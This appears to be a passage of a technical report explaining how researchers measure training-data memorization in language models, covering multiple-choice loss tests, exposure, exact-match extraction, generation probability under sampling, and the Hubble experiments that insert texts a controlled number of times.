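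Other results suggest caution about simple corrections. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested length division and subtraction on models that answer questions about images. Both helped when the correct option was shorter and hurt when it was longer, so the average gain was small or negative. In *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, Cho et al. (2026) found that superficial features of the options affect both raw and length-divided scores. They propose a score based on how much the question changes each option's probability.

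A tester who writes the candidates can avoid most of this by giving them all the same number of tokens, so that the raw rule and the per-token rule always agree. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), a study of whether models know the numerical precision of their own weights, does this with answers such as "16-bit". Random digits are easy to match this way. For names and addresses, the tester can draw a large pool of distractors and keep those with the same token count as the correct answer.

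### Chance level and a correction for guessing

With n candidates, a model that guesses will be right once in n times on average. An accuracy of 40% is therefore better evidence with ten candidates than with four. To compare such tests, researchers rescale the accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)

Correcting 40% accuracy for chance gives 0.15 ÷ 0.75 = 0.20 with four candidates and 0.30 ÷ 0.90 = 0.33 with ten. An older version of the same correction, which *STEER-ME* (2025) uses for economics questions, awards one point for a right answer and deducts 1/(n − 1) points for a wrong one, where n is the number of options. On 100 four-option questions, 40 right and 60 wrong answers earn 40 − 20 = 20 points, or 0.20 per question.

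Some studies, including *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026), replace a negative result with 0. This is convenient for a chart, but it hides accuracies well below chance. An accuracy that low shows that something leads the model to choose the distractors, and a tester should want to know what.

Scores from guessing also vary. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 4, so a score of 33 is weak evidence. A score of 33% on 1,000 questions is much stronger evidence, because it is nearly six standard deviations above chance. To judge a single document, the tester needs many questions from it, since a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

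Correcting for chance with a baseline of 1/n, where n is the number of candidates, assumes that a model would choose evenly among them if it hadn't memorized the answer. Models seldom choose that evenly. If a model correctly answers 45% of unseen four-option questions and 55% of those in its training data, then training on the questions explains about ten points, and the 20 points between chance (25%) and 45% come from something else. Accuracy on matched unseen questions is therefore a better baseline than 1/n, provided that their distractors were written in the same way.

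Accuracy also ignores how close the model came on the questions it got wrong. Qian and colleagues describe a graded measure, the true answer's share of the probability among the candidates. Under the raw rule in the example, A's share is about 0.2% and B's is 99.7%. If further training raised A's log-likelihood from −18 to −13, the model would still choose B, so accuracy would not change, but A's share would rise to 27%. They tested 26 small models in four languages and found that, at this size, the probability of the true answer was a more useful signal than accuracy. Accuracy became more competitive in larger models. Graded measures also help when a model already gets nearly every question right, because the margin can still grow.

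### How distractors set the difficulty

Suppose a biography in the training data states that a woman from the United States was born in Phoenix. If the wrong answers are Lyon, Osaka and Lagos, a model can pick Phoenix from her nationality alone. It can't do that if they are Denver, Dallas and Tucson, so a right answer is better evidence that the model has memorized her birthplace. Because the choice of wrong answers can change the accuracy of the same model, an accuracy of 90% means little unless the report also describes how the tester chose them.

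Researchers usually compromise by drawing distractors from other records of the same type. For example, in one of their tests, Wei and colleagues took the wrong usernames and personality descriptions from other chats in the planted data. For email addresses, they used rules to make distractors that share most of their characters with the true address. This prevents the model from succeeding just because one address fits the person's name, but it also makes the test narrower, because the answer depends on a few characters.

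Distractors drawn from other training records can also hide real memorization, because the model may have memorized those records too and so assign the wrong answers a higher probability than it would assign invented ones. But they prevent the model from choosing the correct answer merely because it is the only candidate that appeared in the training data. They are therefore the better choice for testing whether the model connects a fact to the right person.

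People who write distractors leave clues without noticing. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026) reports that in the benchmark's first version, the right answer was the single longest option in over 55% of questions, against the 25% expected by chance. "Always" appeared 49 times, only in wrong answers, and "may" appeared 13 times, only in right ones. After the benchmark's creators reworded those answers and added detail to 136 distractors, a program could still score 43.2% by always choosing the longest option.

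As a simple check, the tester can remove the context and run the test again. If the true candidates still have lower loss than the distractors, their wording alone gives them an advantage. In a test of whether the model links a person to a fact, the tester should then rewrite the distractors. The check is less decisive when the candidates are passages from the training data, because memorization can also make a passage more probable without a context.

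### Exposure: ranking every possible candidate

For some secrets the tester need not write distractors at all, because the full set of possible answers is known. Carlini and colleagues used this in their 2019 paper *The Secret Sharer*. They inserted random secrets into training data and ranked the true one among all the values it could have had, from lowest loss to highest. Their measure, exposure, is

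exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value)

The code in the sentence "The code for the side door is 493817" is chosen at random from a million possible six-digit codes, and log₂ of a million is about 19.9.

| Rank of the true code | Exposure in bits | Chance of this rank or better without training on the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 17.9 | 1 in 250,000 |
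| 1,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500,000 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |

The last column shows why exposure is attractive. Because the code was random, a model that never trained on it is equally likely to put it at any rank, so the false-positive rate can be calculated by counting ranks. Ordinary loss-based choice is a coarse version of the same measurement. With four candidates, a right answer gives an exposure of at most log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

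Exposure also detects memorization that is far too weak to give the memorized answer the lowest loss. If a code ranks 1,000th out of a million, 999 other codes have lower loss, but it would rank that high by chance only one time in a thousand.

There are too many 16-digit card numbers to score them all, as one could with a million short sentences, so Carlini and colleagues estimated the rank in two ways. The first method scores a random sample of candidates and counts how many have a lower loss than the true one. If none of 10,000 does, the exposure is probably about 12 bits or more, but the sample can't show how much more. The second method fits a smooth curve to the sample's losses and uses it to estimate how rare a loss as low as the true one would be. This can measure higher exposures, but it relies on the curve being right in its extreme tail, where there are few or no observations.

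The exposure calculation doesn't work if somebody chose the secret by hand. The code 123456 would rank near the top in almost any model, whether or not the sentence containing it was in the training data. Exposure is also hard to extend to ordinary prose, because nobody can list all the sentences an author might have written instead.

### Original wording against paraphrases

For prose, a tester can at least write a few of the alternatives. DE-COP, which Duarte and colleagues proposed in 2024, tests whether a model was trained on a book. The model has to pick the book's own wording from among paraphrases. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) describes the procedure. Another language model, Claude 2, writes three paraphrases of a passage. The tester then shows the model being tested the original and the paraphrases as lettered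 options and asks which one is the exact text. Models often favor a particular letter, so the tester repeats the question with the options in all 24 possible orders and records how often the model picks the original.

Since the model only replies with a letter, DE-COP also works on commercial services that return no probabilities. Used this way, it isn't strictly a loss-based choice, but it has the same structure and weaknesses. The 24 orders are not independent pieces of evidence, since they all use the same four texts. Duarte and colleagues intended the method for whole documents, where the tester combines the results of many passages.

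The paraphrases cause most of the difficulty. *Copyright Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the published DE-COP data contained error messages, half-finished sentences, and paraphrases between 20% and 250% as long as the original. A model can reject an option that stops mid-sentence without having memorized any of the novel. Even a flawless paraphrase is machine-written, and a model may be able to tell a novelist's prose from a chatbot's. The tester therefore has to run the same test on comparable books that the model can't have been trained on, with paraphrases from the same source, and compare the results.

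Wei and colleagues avoided the problem by taking existing pairs of sentences with the same meaning and randomly choosing one from each pair to insert into the training data. Neither sentence is the "original", so the inserted one has no systematic advantage in style, and a model trained on neither should pick it half the time. This is a much cleaner test than DE-COP, but only someone who controls the training data can run it.

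### Reading a right or wrong choice

The main advantage of a choice test is that it can reveal a preference too weak to affect what the model writes. Suppose a model gives the true surname in some record a probability of 0.2% and each of nine distractors 0.02%. It chooses the true surname by a margin of ten to one, but would generate it only once in 500 attempts on average. The Hubble models, for instance, could choose a person's random identifier from a list even when they did not generate it from a prompt containing only the name.

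A right choice may also come from general knowledge. One of the Hubble test sets pairs a sensible sentence with a copy that replaces one word with an unsuitable synonym. Models that had never seen the set chose the sensible sentence more than 96% of the time, so high accuracy on such a test is not evidence of memorization. A right choice also does not show that the training text used the same wording, since a model that read the same fact in other words may prefer the same answer.

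Wrong choices are at least as hard to interpret. Suppose that, in the three-candidate example, A's log-likelihood was −26 before the model trained on the passage and is −18 now. The model has become about 3,000 times more likely to produce A, but the raw rule still selects B, which was already a common phrase. A tester with a copy of the model from before training could find this change by comparing the two scores for A. Without that copy, using different distractors might be enough to reverse the result.

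The test format can also hide memorization. Wei and colleagues inserted some WinoGrande sentences into the training data as questions with two listed options, then tested the model on them as sentences with a blank to fill. The more often the model had seen an item as a question, the worse it did on the fill-in-the-blank version. Someone who saw only the fill-in-the-blank results would have concluded that the model had not memorized those items.

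## Generating the continuation and checking for an exact match

A multiple-choice test shows only that a model ranks the true account number above the other numbers on the tester's list. To test whether the model can produce the number, the tester gives it the text that comes before the number, lets it generate ten tokens, and compares them with the true digits.

For ordinary passages, most researchers follow the same procedure:

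1. Take a 100-token passage from the training data and cut it in the middle. The first 50 tokens are the prefix and the last 50 are the suffix.
2. Give the model the prefix exactly as it stands in the training data.
3. Generate 50 tokens with greedy decoding.
4. Compare the output with the suffix token by token. The score is 1 if all 50 are the same and 0 otherwise.
5. Repeat this for many passages and report the share that scored 1.

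Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) call this discoverable extraction in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, and note that developers routinely report extraction rates when they release a model.

A tester who has the model's probabilities can check in a single pass over the passage whether greedy decoding would reproduce the suffix, without generating any text. The model's output is identical to the true text until the first mistake, so greedy decoding reproduces the whole suffix if and only if each true token is the most probable one given the true text before it.

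### How the split and the decoding change the result

A suffix has to be long enough that a model is unlikely to complete it through general skill. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that 50 tokens of their data correspond to 127 characters on average, longer than a typical English sentence. Shorter suffixes give much higher exact-match rates. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of 10-token suffixes from Wikipedia articles in its training data, but 0.74% of 50-token ones. Some of the 10-token matches are predictable text, which the model also completes in articles it wasn't trained on.

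Other studies split passages differently. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization* used a 32-token prefix and a 32-token suffix, *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) used a 100-token prefix and a 32-token suffix, and *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) used a 50-token prefix and a 500-token suffix. Their rates are not comparable. If a model gives every true token a probability of 98%, its chance of sampling the whole suffix is 52% for 32 tokens, 36% for 50 tokens and 0.004% for 500 tokens.

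A longer prefix usually reveals more memorized text, because it leaves fewer plausible continuations. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, correctly produced the first 25 digits of π under greedy decoding when prompted with "3.14159", and the first 799 when prompted with "pi is 3.14159". The model had memorized the digits in both cases, but the shorter prompt retrieved only a few of them.

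*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) reports that longer prefixes helped less with four-token names than with 50-token suffixes. A likely reason is that a model can produce a name like "United States of America" without a specific prompt.

According to *Apertus* (2025), which describes a family of open models, earlier research found that recall is strongest when the prefix is at the start of the context window (the text a model processes at once) and weakens as the prefix moves away from it. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) took its 64 tokens from the start of each 2,048-token training sequence, so its rates may be higher than they would have been at random positions.

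Greedy decoding takes little compute and is repeatable, but it picks the most probable token at each step and can miss the continuation that is most probable as a whole. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several of the most probable partial continuations at each step. When Carlini, Lee and colleagues kept 100, the share of suffixes reproduced rose by just under two percentage points on average. Sampling makes a larger difference, because the same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

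### Scores for an imperfect match

A suffix with 49 correct tokens and one wrong comma fails the exact-match test just as gibberish does. Researchers therefore also use several more forgiving scores:

- Tokens matched before the first error. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models*, call this the prefix match length.
- The share of positions at which the output and the suffix have the same token, which *Emergent and Predictable Memorization* calls the memorization score.
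- Answer at the start of the output. For a short answer such as a birthplace, the score is 1 if the output begins with it, whatever comes afterwards.
- Word recall, the share of the true text's words that appear anywhere in the output.
- ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps. For two texts of equal length, the score is the length of that series divided by the length of either text.
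- Edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the output into the true text.

Suppose the true suffix is "the meeting moved to Leeds on the ninth of May", with one token per word, and the model generates ten tokens.

| Output | Exact match | Tokens before first error | Matching positions | Word recall | ROUGE-L | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
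| the meeting moved to Leeds on the fourth of May | 0 | 7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| the whole meeting moved to Leeds on the ninth of | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2 |
| on the ninth of May the meeting moved to Leeds | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 10 |

The second output is the true text with one extra word, which shifts every word after it. The two position-based scores are therefore almost zero, while ROUGE-L and edit distance barely change. Word recall does not depend on word order, and it would also give a perfect score to "She was born in Denver and moved to Phoenix" when the true birthplace is Phoenix.

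The first output scores well on every measure that allows inexact matches, but it has the wrong date, which may be the only thing worth protecting. Hayes and colleagues give a real example from Pythia 12B. The prefix introduces a Japanese handball player, and the true suffix states that he competed in the 1988 Summer Olympics. Greedy decoding reproduced the suffix but replaced 1988 with 1984 both times it occurs. The output is about 90% right by edit distance, but the year is the one detail that the model could not have taken from other articles about handball players. Testers should check sensitive tokens in names, dates and numbers separately.

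Counting the matching tokens before the first error helps find the worst cases. If each token has a 90% chance of matching, the average run is nine tokens, but about one passage in 200 will have a run of 50 or more. Li and colleagues found that run lengths roughly followed this pattern, a geometric distribution, when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model on question-and-answer data. On medical questions, the longest run exceeded ten words by the tenth pass over the data, when the average training loss was still above 1.0. A small random sample will probably miss the few passages with the longest runs.

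Scores that allow partial matches also need a cutoff and a baseline. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) counted a continuation as a match if its edit similarity to the true one exceeded 0.8, while *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* required a ROUGE-L of at least 0.5. ROUGE-L is normally well above zero even without memorization, because any two English texts share some words, like "the" and "of", in the same order. In the Apertus tests, unrelated books scored about 0.18.

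The choice of score can change the headline figure considerably. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 training passages from Wikipedia. Greedy decoding reproduced 0.61% of the suffixes exactly and 1.62% with up to five edits, while the rates on articles written after training stayed near zero. (Methods that search for near copies, instead of checking one output, find more still.)

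### Two meanings of k

Papers on extraction often attach the letter k to the word "memorized" or "extractable", but it can stand for two unrelated quantities.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues call a string k-eidetic memorized if some prompt makes the model output it and the string appears in at most k training documents. A low k is more worrying, because text from a single web page is more likely to reveal a private detail than a widely copied licence is. Since k counts documents rather than occurrences, it is 1 for a string of 87 random characters that they extracted from GPT-2, which occurred ten times in a single document.

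Carlini, Lee and colleagues call a string extractable with k tokens of context if the model generates it by greedy decoding when prompted with k tokens that directly precede it somewhere in the training data. For example, if a training document contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

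A phone number could satisfy both definitions with different values of k. If it appears on three web pages, and the model outputs it when prompted with the 50 tokens that precede it on one of them, it is 3-eidetic memorized and extractable with 50 tokens of context. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization* calls the second property "k-extractible" or "k-memorized". In that paper, a "32-memorized" sequence is one that the model completes from 32 tokens, regardless of how many documents contain it.

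An outsider can search for memorized text without having the training data. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, some prompted with a few words of web text and some with no prompt, and ranked them with scores such as the loss divided by the text's compressed size. They then inspected 1,800 promising samples and confirmed 604 memorized examples with OpenAI's help. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) later applied the same idea on a larger scale, generating a billion tokens from each of several open models and searching the training data for every 50-token sequence in the output.

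The 604 examples extracted from GPT-2 were a minute fraction of its 40 gigabytes of training text. Prompting a model with prefixes from its training data reveals far more memorized text. Carlini, Lee and colleagues had the training data for GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, and used this method to estimate that it could reproduce at least 1% of that data, the Pile.

### Model size, duplicates and prompt length

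Much of the later research followed the approach of a 2022 study by Carlini, Lee and colleagues. They tested the four models of the GPT-Neo family, which range from 125 million weights to 6 billion (GPT-J). A random sample of the Pile would have contained almost no heavily repeated text, so they chose about 500,000 passages to cover a wide range of lengths and duplicate counts. They prompted each model with all but the last 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it generated those 50 tokens exactly.

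They found that the share of suffixes reproduced rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of three quantities:

- Model size. A tenfold increase in weights added 19 percentage points.
- Duplicate count. Models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times, but often reproduced those that occurred hundreds of times.
- Prompt length. The largest model reproduced 33% of suffixes after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

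The percentages themselves mean little because the sample contained so many duplicates. On a random sample of 1,000-token passages, the largest model reproduced only 7% of the suffixes.

Larger models also predict unseen text better, which could have produced the same trend without memorization. To check this, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 XL reproduced about 6% of the suffixes, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger GPT-2 models did no better than smaller ones. Most of GPT-2's successes were number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. This is convincing evidence that the trend with size reflects memorization. Any overlap between the two datasets would raise GPT-2's rate and make the gap smaller.

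The results for duplicates only partly held for other models. T5, a family of models that fill in deleted words instead of continuing a text, was more likely to restore passages that occurred 138 to 158 times than passages that occurred 159 to 196 times. The first group consisted mostly of blank space, which is easy to predict. OPT models showed the same trends as GPT-Neo but reproduced far less of the Pile. Even one with 66 billion weights reproduced less than the smallest GPT-Neo model. The OPT developers had removed duplicates and used a somewhat different dataset, and the researchers could not establish which of these caused the difference.

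Later researchers accepted the three trends but questioned how memorization was measured. Carlini, Lee and colleagues had left out random sampling because it favours novel text and they wanted to find as much memorized text as possible. That is reasonable if the model gets one attempt, but Hayes and colleagues pointed out that real users can prompt it again.

### Generation probability and repeated attempts

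The generation probability of a suffix, p, is the probability that a model, sampling from the prefix, produces the whole suffix in one attempt. It is the product of the probabilities of the suffix's tokens, which a tester can get from one pass over the passage. The tester can use the same pass to calculate p for other splits between prefix and suffix, since moving the split only changes which token probabilities are multiplied.

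The tester has to calculate the probabilities for the method used to sample from the model. Hayes and colleagues used top-k sampling with k = 40 (a third meaning of k), which draws each token from the 40 most probable. The tester sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the remaining 40 probabilities to sum to 1. If any token of the suffix falls outside the top 40 at its step, p is zero.

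If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Generation probability | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

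Solving for n gives the number of attempts needed for a chosen chance of success, q:

n = log(1 − q) ÷ log(1 − p)

Someone needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of generating a suffix whose probability is 0.1%. Needing that many attempts does little to protect a credit card number, because a thief can check each candidate elsewhere and discard the failures. Hayes and colleagues sampled 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies agreed with the formula.

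Studies can report the same outputs in two ways. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) generates ten continuations per prompt and reports both the share of all continuations that match and the share of prompts with at least one match. Neither share determines the other. If one passage in ten always matches and the rest never do, both shares are 10%. If every passage matches a tenth of the time, the share of continuations is still 10%, but the share of prompts is about 65%, and a user who keeps sampling could extract any of the passages.

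### How much greedy decoding misses

In their main experiment, Hayes and colleagues used 10,000 passages from the Pile's collection of emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company. They compared greedy decoding with top-40 sampling on Pythia models of several sizes, using the usual 50-token prefix and suffix.

| Model | Exact match with greedy decoding | Highest rate with top-40 sampling, given enough attempts |
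|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

The smaller model's maximum sampling rate is almost seven times its greedy rate, but the maximum seems to count every suffix that top-40 sampling can produce, including those that might take millions of attempts. With unlimited attempts, any suffix with a probability above zero eventually appears. About 9,000 of the 10,000 suffixes had a probability of zero because at least one of their tokens fell outside the top 40.

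With few attempts, sampling reproduces fewer suffixes than greedy decoding. For Pythia 2.8B, Hayes and colleagues had to allow more than 17 attempts before the share of suffixes with at least a 50% chance of appearing approached the greedy rate. For a 99.9% chance, they had to allow more than 169. By the formula above, both combinations correspond to a generation probability p of about 4%, so about as many suffixes had a p above 4% as greedy decoding reproduced, though not necessarily the same ones. Each combination of attempts and required chance is a threshold on p, so readers can work out all of these rates if a study reports the distribution of p.

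The two methods can also rank models differently by how much they leak. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size that was also trained on the Pile, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate under sampling at every number of attempts.

Given many attempts, a model might produce a suffix by luck without having memorized it. Hayes and colleagues tested this with 10,000 emails from a 2007 collection for training spam filters. Given 500,000 attempts, Pythia 2.8B had at least a 90% chance of producing the suffix for only 0.3% of these emails, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. This supports their view that nearly all the Enron matches come from memorization. However, the two collections differ in source and style, so the spam-filter emails are not closely matched controls.

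Cooper, Lemley and colleagues count a suffix as extracted if its generation probability is at least 0.1%. For a 50-token suffix, that requires a geometric mean probability of about 87% per token. At most nine of the tokens can be ones that are not the model's first choice, because each such token has a probability of at most one half, and ten of them would bring the product below 0.1%. By this standard, 1.42% of the Wikipedia suffixes count as extracted from OLMo 2 32B, compared with 0.61% under greedy decoding.

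### Two texts that loss and exact match rank in opposite order

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, however small its lead. Two invented 50-token suffixes show the effect. In Text 1, every true token is the most probable one, with a probability of only 0.6, so greedy decoding reproduces the whole suffix. In Text 2, 49 true tokens have a probability of 0.99, but the remaining one has 0.45 and another token has 0.5 at that step, so greedy decoding doesn't produce an exact match.

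| | Text 1 | Text 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per token | 0.51 nats | 0.03 nats |
| Exact match with greedy decoding | Yes | No |
| Generation probability | 8 in a trillion | 27.5% |
| Chance of at least one success in ten samples | 8 in 100 billion | 96% |

The generation probability of Text 1 is 0.6⁵⁰, and that of Text 2 is 0.99⁴⁹ × 0.45. Text 2 looks far better memorized by loss, but only Text 1 counts as memorized by exact match. Sampling would probably produce Text 2 within a few attempts. A 95% chance of producing Text 1 would require about 12 years of sampling at a thousand attempts per second, but greedy decoding would produce it on the first attempt.

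Hayes and colleagues found real cases like Text 2. For one passage, Pythia 12B ranked every token of the true suffix first except the 37th, which it ranked second. Greedy decoding took the wrong token there and never returned to the true text. Top-40 sampling produced the whole suffix with a probability of 16.2%, or about once in six attempts.

Generation probability also depends on the sampling settings. Many services let users lower the temperature, which makes the most probable tokens even more probable. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one other token has all the remaining probability at each step, the generation probability of Text 1 rises about a thousandfold, to one in 100 million, and that of Text 2 rises to 44%. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, so Text 1 goes to 100%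 and Text 2 falls to zero. A tester who reports a generation probability should therefore state both the model and its sampling settings.

### What a match can and cannot reveal

An exact match shows that the model can output the content in full, which neither a low loss nor a correct multiple-choice answer shows. If a model completes a ten-digit account number, anyone who types the words before it can get the number. For random content like this, a match is also strong evidence of memorization.

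With ordinary text, a match does not by itself show that the model memorized the passage, as GPT-2's completions of passages from the Pile illustrate. A match also does not identify the source, since a model that correctly continues a famous speech may have learned it from any of hundreds of copies.

A match also does not show that ordinary users will encounter the text, because the test supplies 50 tokens of the original, which few people would type by accident. Carlini, Lee and colleagues note that someone who needs an exact 100-token prompt to extract a string will probably never extract it. But they argue that auditors have to use such prompts, because nobody knows another way to find most of what a model has memorized.

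A failed match may only mean that the prompt was wrong. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted 273 of their GPT-2 examples with short prompts from the web. The model did not reliably reproduce any of them from the same short prompt, but it generated nearly all of them with high probability when given all the text that preceded the memorized part.

An output can also fail to match because the model produced a different training text. Many documents can share a prefix and then diverge, and the standard test accepts only the suffix the tester picked. For passages that occurred 100 times in the Pile, Carlini, Lee and colleagues found that 15.8% of outputs matched the chosen suffix, while 32.6% appeared somewhere in the training data. Searching the whole dataset for every output takes a lot of computation, so they used the standard test for their main results.

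## Experiments that insert text into training a known number of times

Many passages that occur hundreds of times in ordinary training data are licences, page templates or runs of blank space, which a model could predict well after only a few copies. If a model reproduces one of them, the reason could be the number of copies or how easy the text is to predict, as with the mostly blank passages that T5 restored well.

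An experimenter can separate the two explanations by randomly choosing how many times each passage appears in the training data. For example, a random number generator could set the number of copies for each of 1,000 similar passages. The groups with different numbers of copies will then be alike on average in difficulty, subject and style, and in ways nobody thought to measure. If the passages with 16 copies have a lower loss after training than the passages with none, by more than chance would explain, the copies caused the difference.

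A result like this can show how much 16 copies lower the average loss on a group of passages, but the model might have predicted any single low-loss passage well without the copies. The argument also assumes that copies of one passage don't change the loss on another, which is false in some of the experiments below.

### The design of Hubble

Wei and colleagues first described Hubble in October 2025, and a later version appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. The eight core models cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion weights), two amounts of training data (100 billion and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of that data. The standard models trained on filtered English web pages. The "perturbed" models trained on almost the same pages in the same order, with extra texts inserted.

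The researchers prepared the perturbed data in three steps:

1. They searched the web pages for the texts they planned to insert and deleted 7,540 matching documents, less than 0.002% of the total. For short test questions, which match too many pages by accident, they dropped the question instead.
2. They randomly assigned each text to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. Some smaller datasets used only 0, 1, 16 and 256.
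3. They placed each copy between two ordinary documents in a 2,048-token training sequence, never cutting a copy in half and never putting two in one sequence.

The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. The perturbed models did as well as their unperturbed counterparts on general benchmarks. The researchers gave fewer texts a high number of copies to save space. For every text with 256 copies, there were about two with 64, five with 16, ten with 4, ten with 1 and 28 with none.

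A tester can use two controls. The zero-copy texts show how well the perturbed model predicts similar texts that it never saw, while the standard twin shows the loss on the same text in a model trained without any of the insertions. The two controls can lead to different estimates. Suppose biographies have an average loss of 1.2 nats per token in the standard model. In the perturbed model, the loss is 0.3 on biographies with 16 copies and 0.9 on those with no copies. The loss on the repeated biographies is therefore 0.9 lower than in the twin. But the loss on the unseen biographies is also 0.3 lower, because the model learned the template they all share, so only the remaining 0.6 comes from copies of the individual biographies.

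These numbers are invented, but the effect is real: the perturbed Hubble models gave unseen biographies a higher likelihood than the standard models did.

Each combination of size and data was trained only once, since an 8-billion-weight model took 7,620 GPU-hours even on the smaller corpus. Having only one run matters less for averages than for results on single texts. Hayes and colleagues found that changing the order of the training data hardly changed the AUC but often reversed the decision on an individual passage.

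Wei and colleagues also checked whether the different kinds of inserted text affected one another. They trained three more 1-billion-weight models, one with only the book, news and paraphrase texts, one with only the personal data and one with only the test questions. Each behaved like the model that received all three. This suggests that biographies and test questions have little influence on each other, but the comparison can't detect influence between two biographies or two questions from the same test.

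### One probe for each kind of text

The researchers chose a main probe for each kind of text and added others for some of them.

| Inserted text | Main probe |
|---|---|
| 1,000-character passages from popular books, unpopular books and recent Wikipedia articles | Loss |
| One sentence from each pair with the same meaning | Choice between the two sentences |
| Synthetic biographies, and the openings of human-rights court cases | Generation of a missing detail |
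| Chats under invented usernames | Choice among ten usernames or ten personality descriptions |
| PopQA (factual questions) | Generation of a short answer |
| MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande (knowledge and common sense) | Choice among the test's own answers |
| ELLie (sentences with omitted words) | Generation and loss |
| MUNCH (suitable and unsuitable word choices) | Choice and loss |

The book and Wikipedia passages allow a direct comparison of two probes, because Wei and colleagues scored them by generation as well as by loss. On Wikipedia passages, in the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, loss responded at four copies and exact match only at 16. (They call the exact-match score k-eidetic memorization, but it measures what Carlini, Lee and colleagues call extractability with 50 tokens of context.)

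Part of this gap comes from how hard the generation test was. The model had to reproduce 100 tokens, twice the usual length, after a 50-token prefix. If a model ranks the true token first at 97% of positions and its errors are independent, it will pass a 100-token test about 5% of the time and a 50-token test about 22% of the time. A shorter suffix might have shown a difference with fewer copies. No passages had between 4 and 16 copies, so exact match could also start to show a difference well below 16.

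Generation can be as sensitive a probe as multiple choice. The models trained on 100 billion tokens improved after a single copy on PopQA, where they have to produce only a short answer, and also on HellaSwag and PIQA, which are choice tests. In the paraphrase pairs, the models began to prefer the inserted sentence at four copies. The tests use different texts, so the results don't rank the probes cleanly, but they suggest that the amount of text the model has to get right matters as much as the method.

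The researchers expected the models to memorize popular books better than unpopular ones, because other web pages discuss and quote them. The smaller models showed no noticeable difference, and the larger ones showed only a slight one.

### How many copies make a single passage detectable

A significant difference between group averages doesn't mean that a tester can tell which individual passages were in the training data. For that, Wei and colleagues report the AUC of the loss, always using zero-copy texts as the non-members. These are the results for unpopular books and models trained on 500 billion tokens:

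| Copies | 8B, trained on the copies | 8B standard twin, trained on none | 1B, trained on the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.522 | 0.520 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.486 | 0.504 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.495 | 0.552 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.540 | 0.730 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 0.545 | 0.999 |

The standard twin never saw any of these passages, so its true AUC is 0.5 and any departure from that is due to chance. The departures are largest at 64 and 256 copies, where the groups are smallest. At one copy, the perturbed model's AUC of 0.539 is barely above the standard twin's 0.522 on the same passages, so it is little evidence of memorization.

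With 16 copies the signal was clear but still unreliable for a single passage, and with 64 it was almost perfect. The smaller model needed about four times as many copies as the larger one to reach an AUC of 0.73. Among three 1-billion-weight models with 8, 16 and 32 layers, the deeper ones memorized slightly more.

Other texts became detectable with fewer copies. At 16 copies, the AUC for the larger model was 0.897 on biographies and 0.857 on MMLU questions. So the number of copies a model needs to memorize a text depends on the text, even for one model and one probe.

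When the researchers put all the inserted book passages into one group, the AUC was 0.629. That figure is simply the average of the five AUCs for the larger model, weighted by the number of passages at each count:

(10 × 0.539 + 10 × 0.556 + 5 × 0.732 + 2 × 0.996 + 1 × 1.0) ÷ 28 = 0.629

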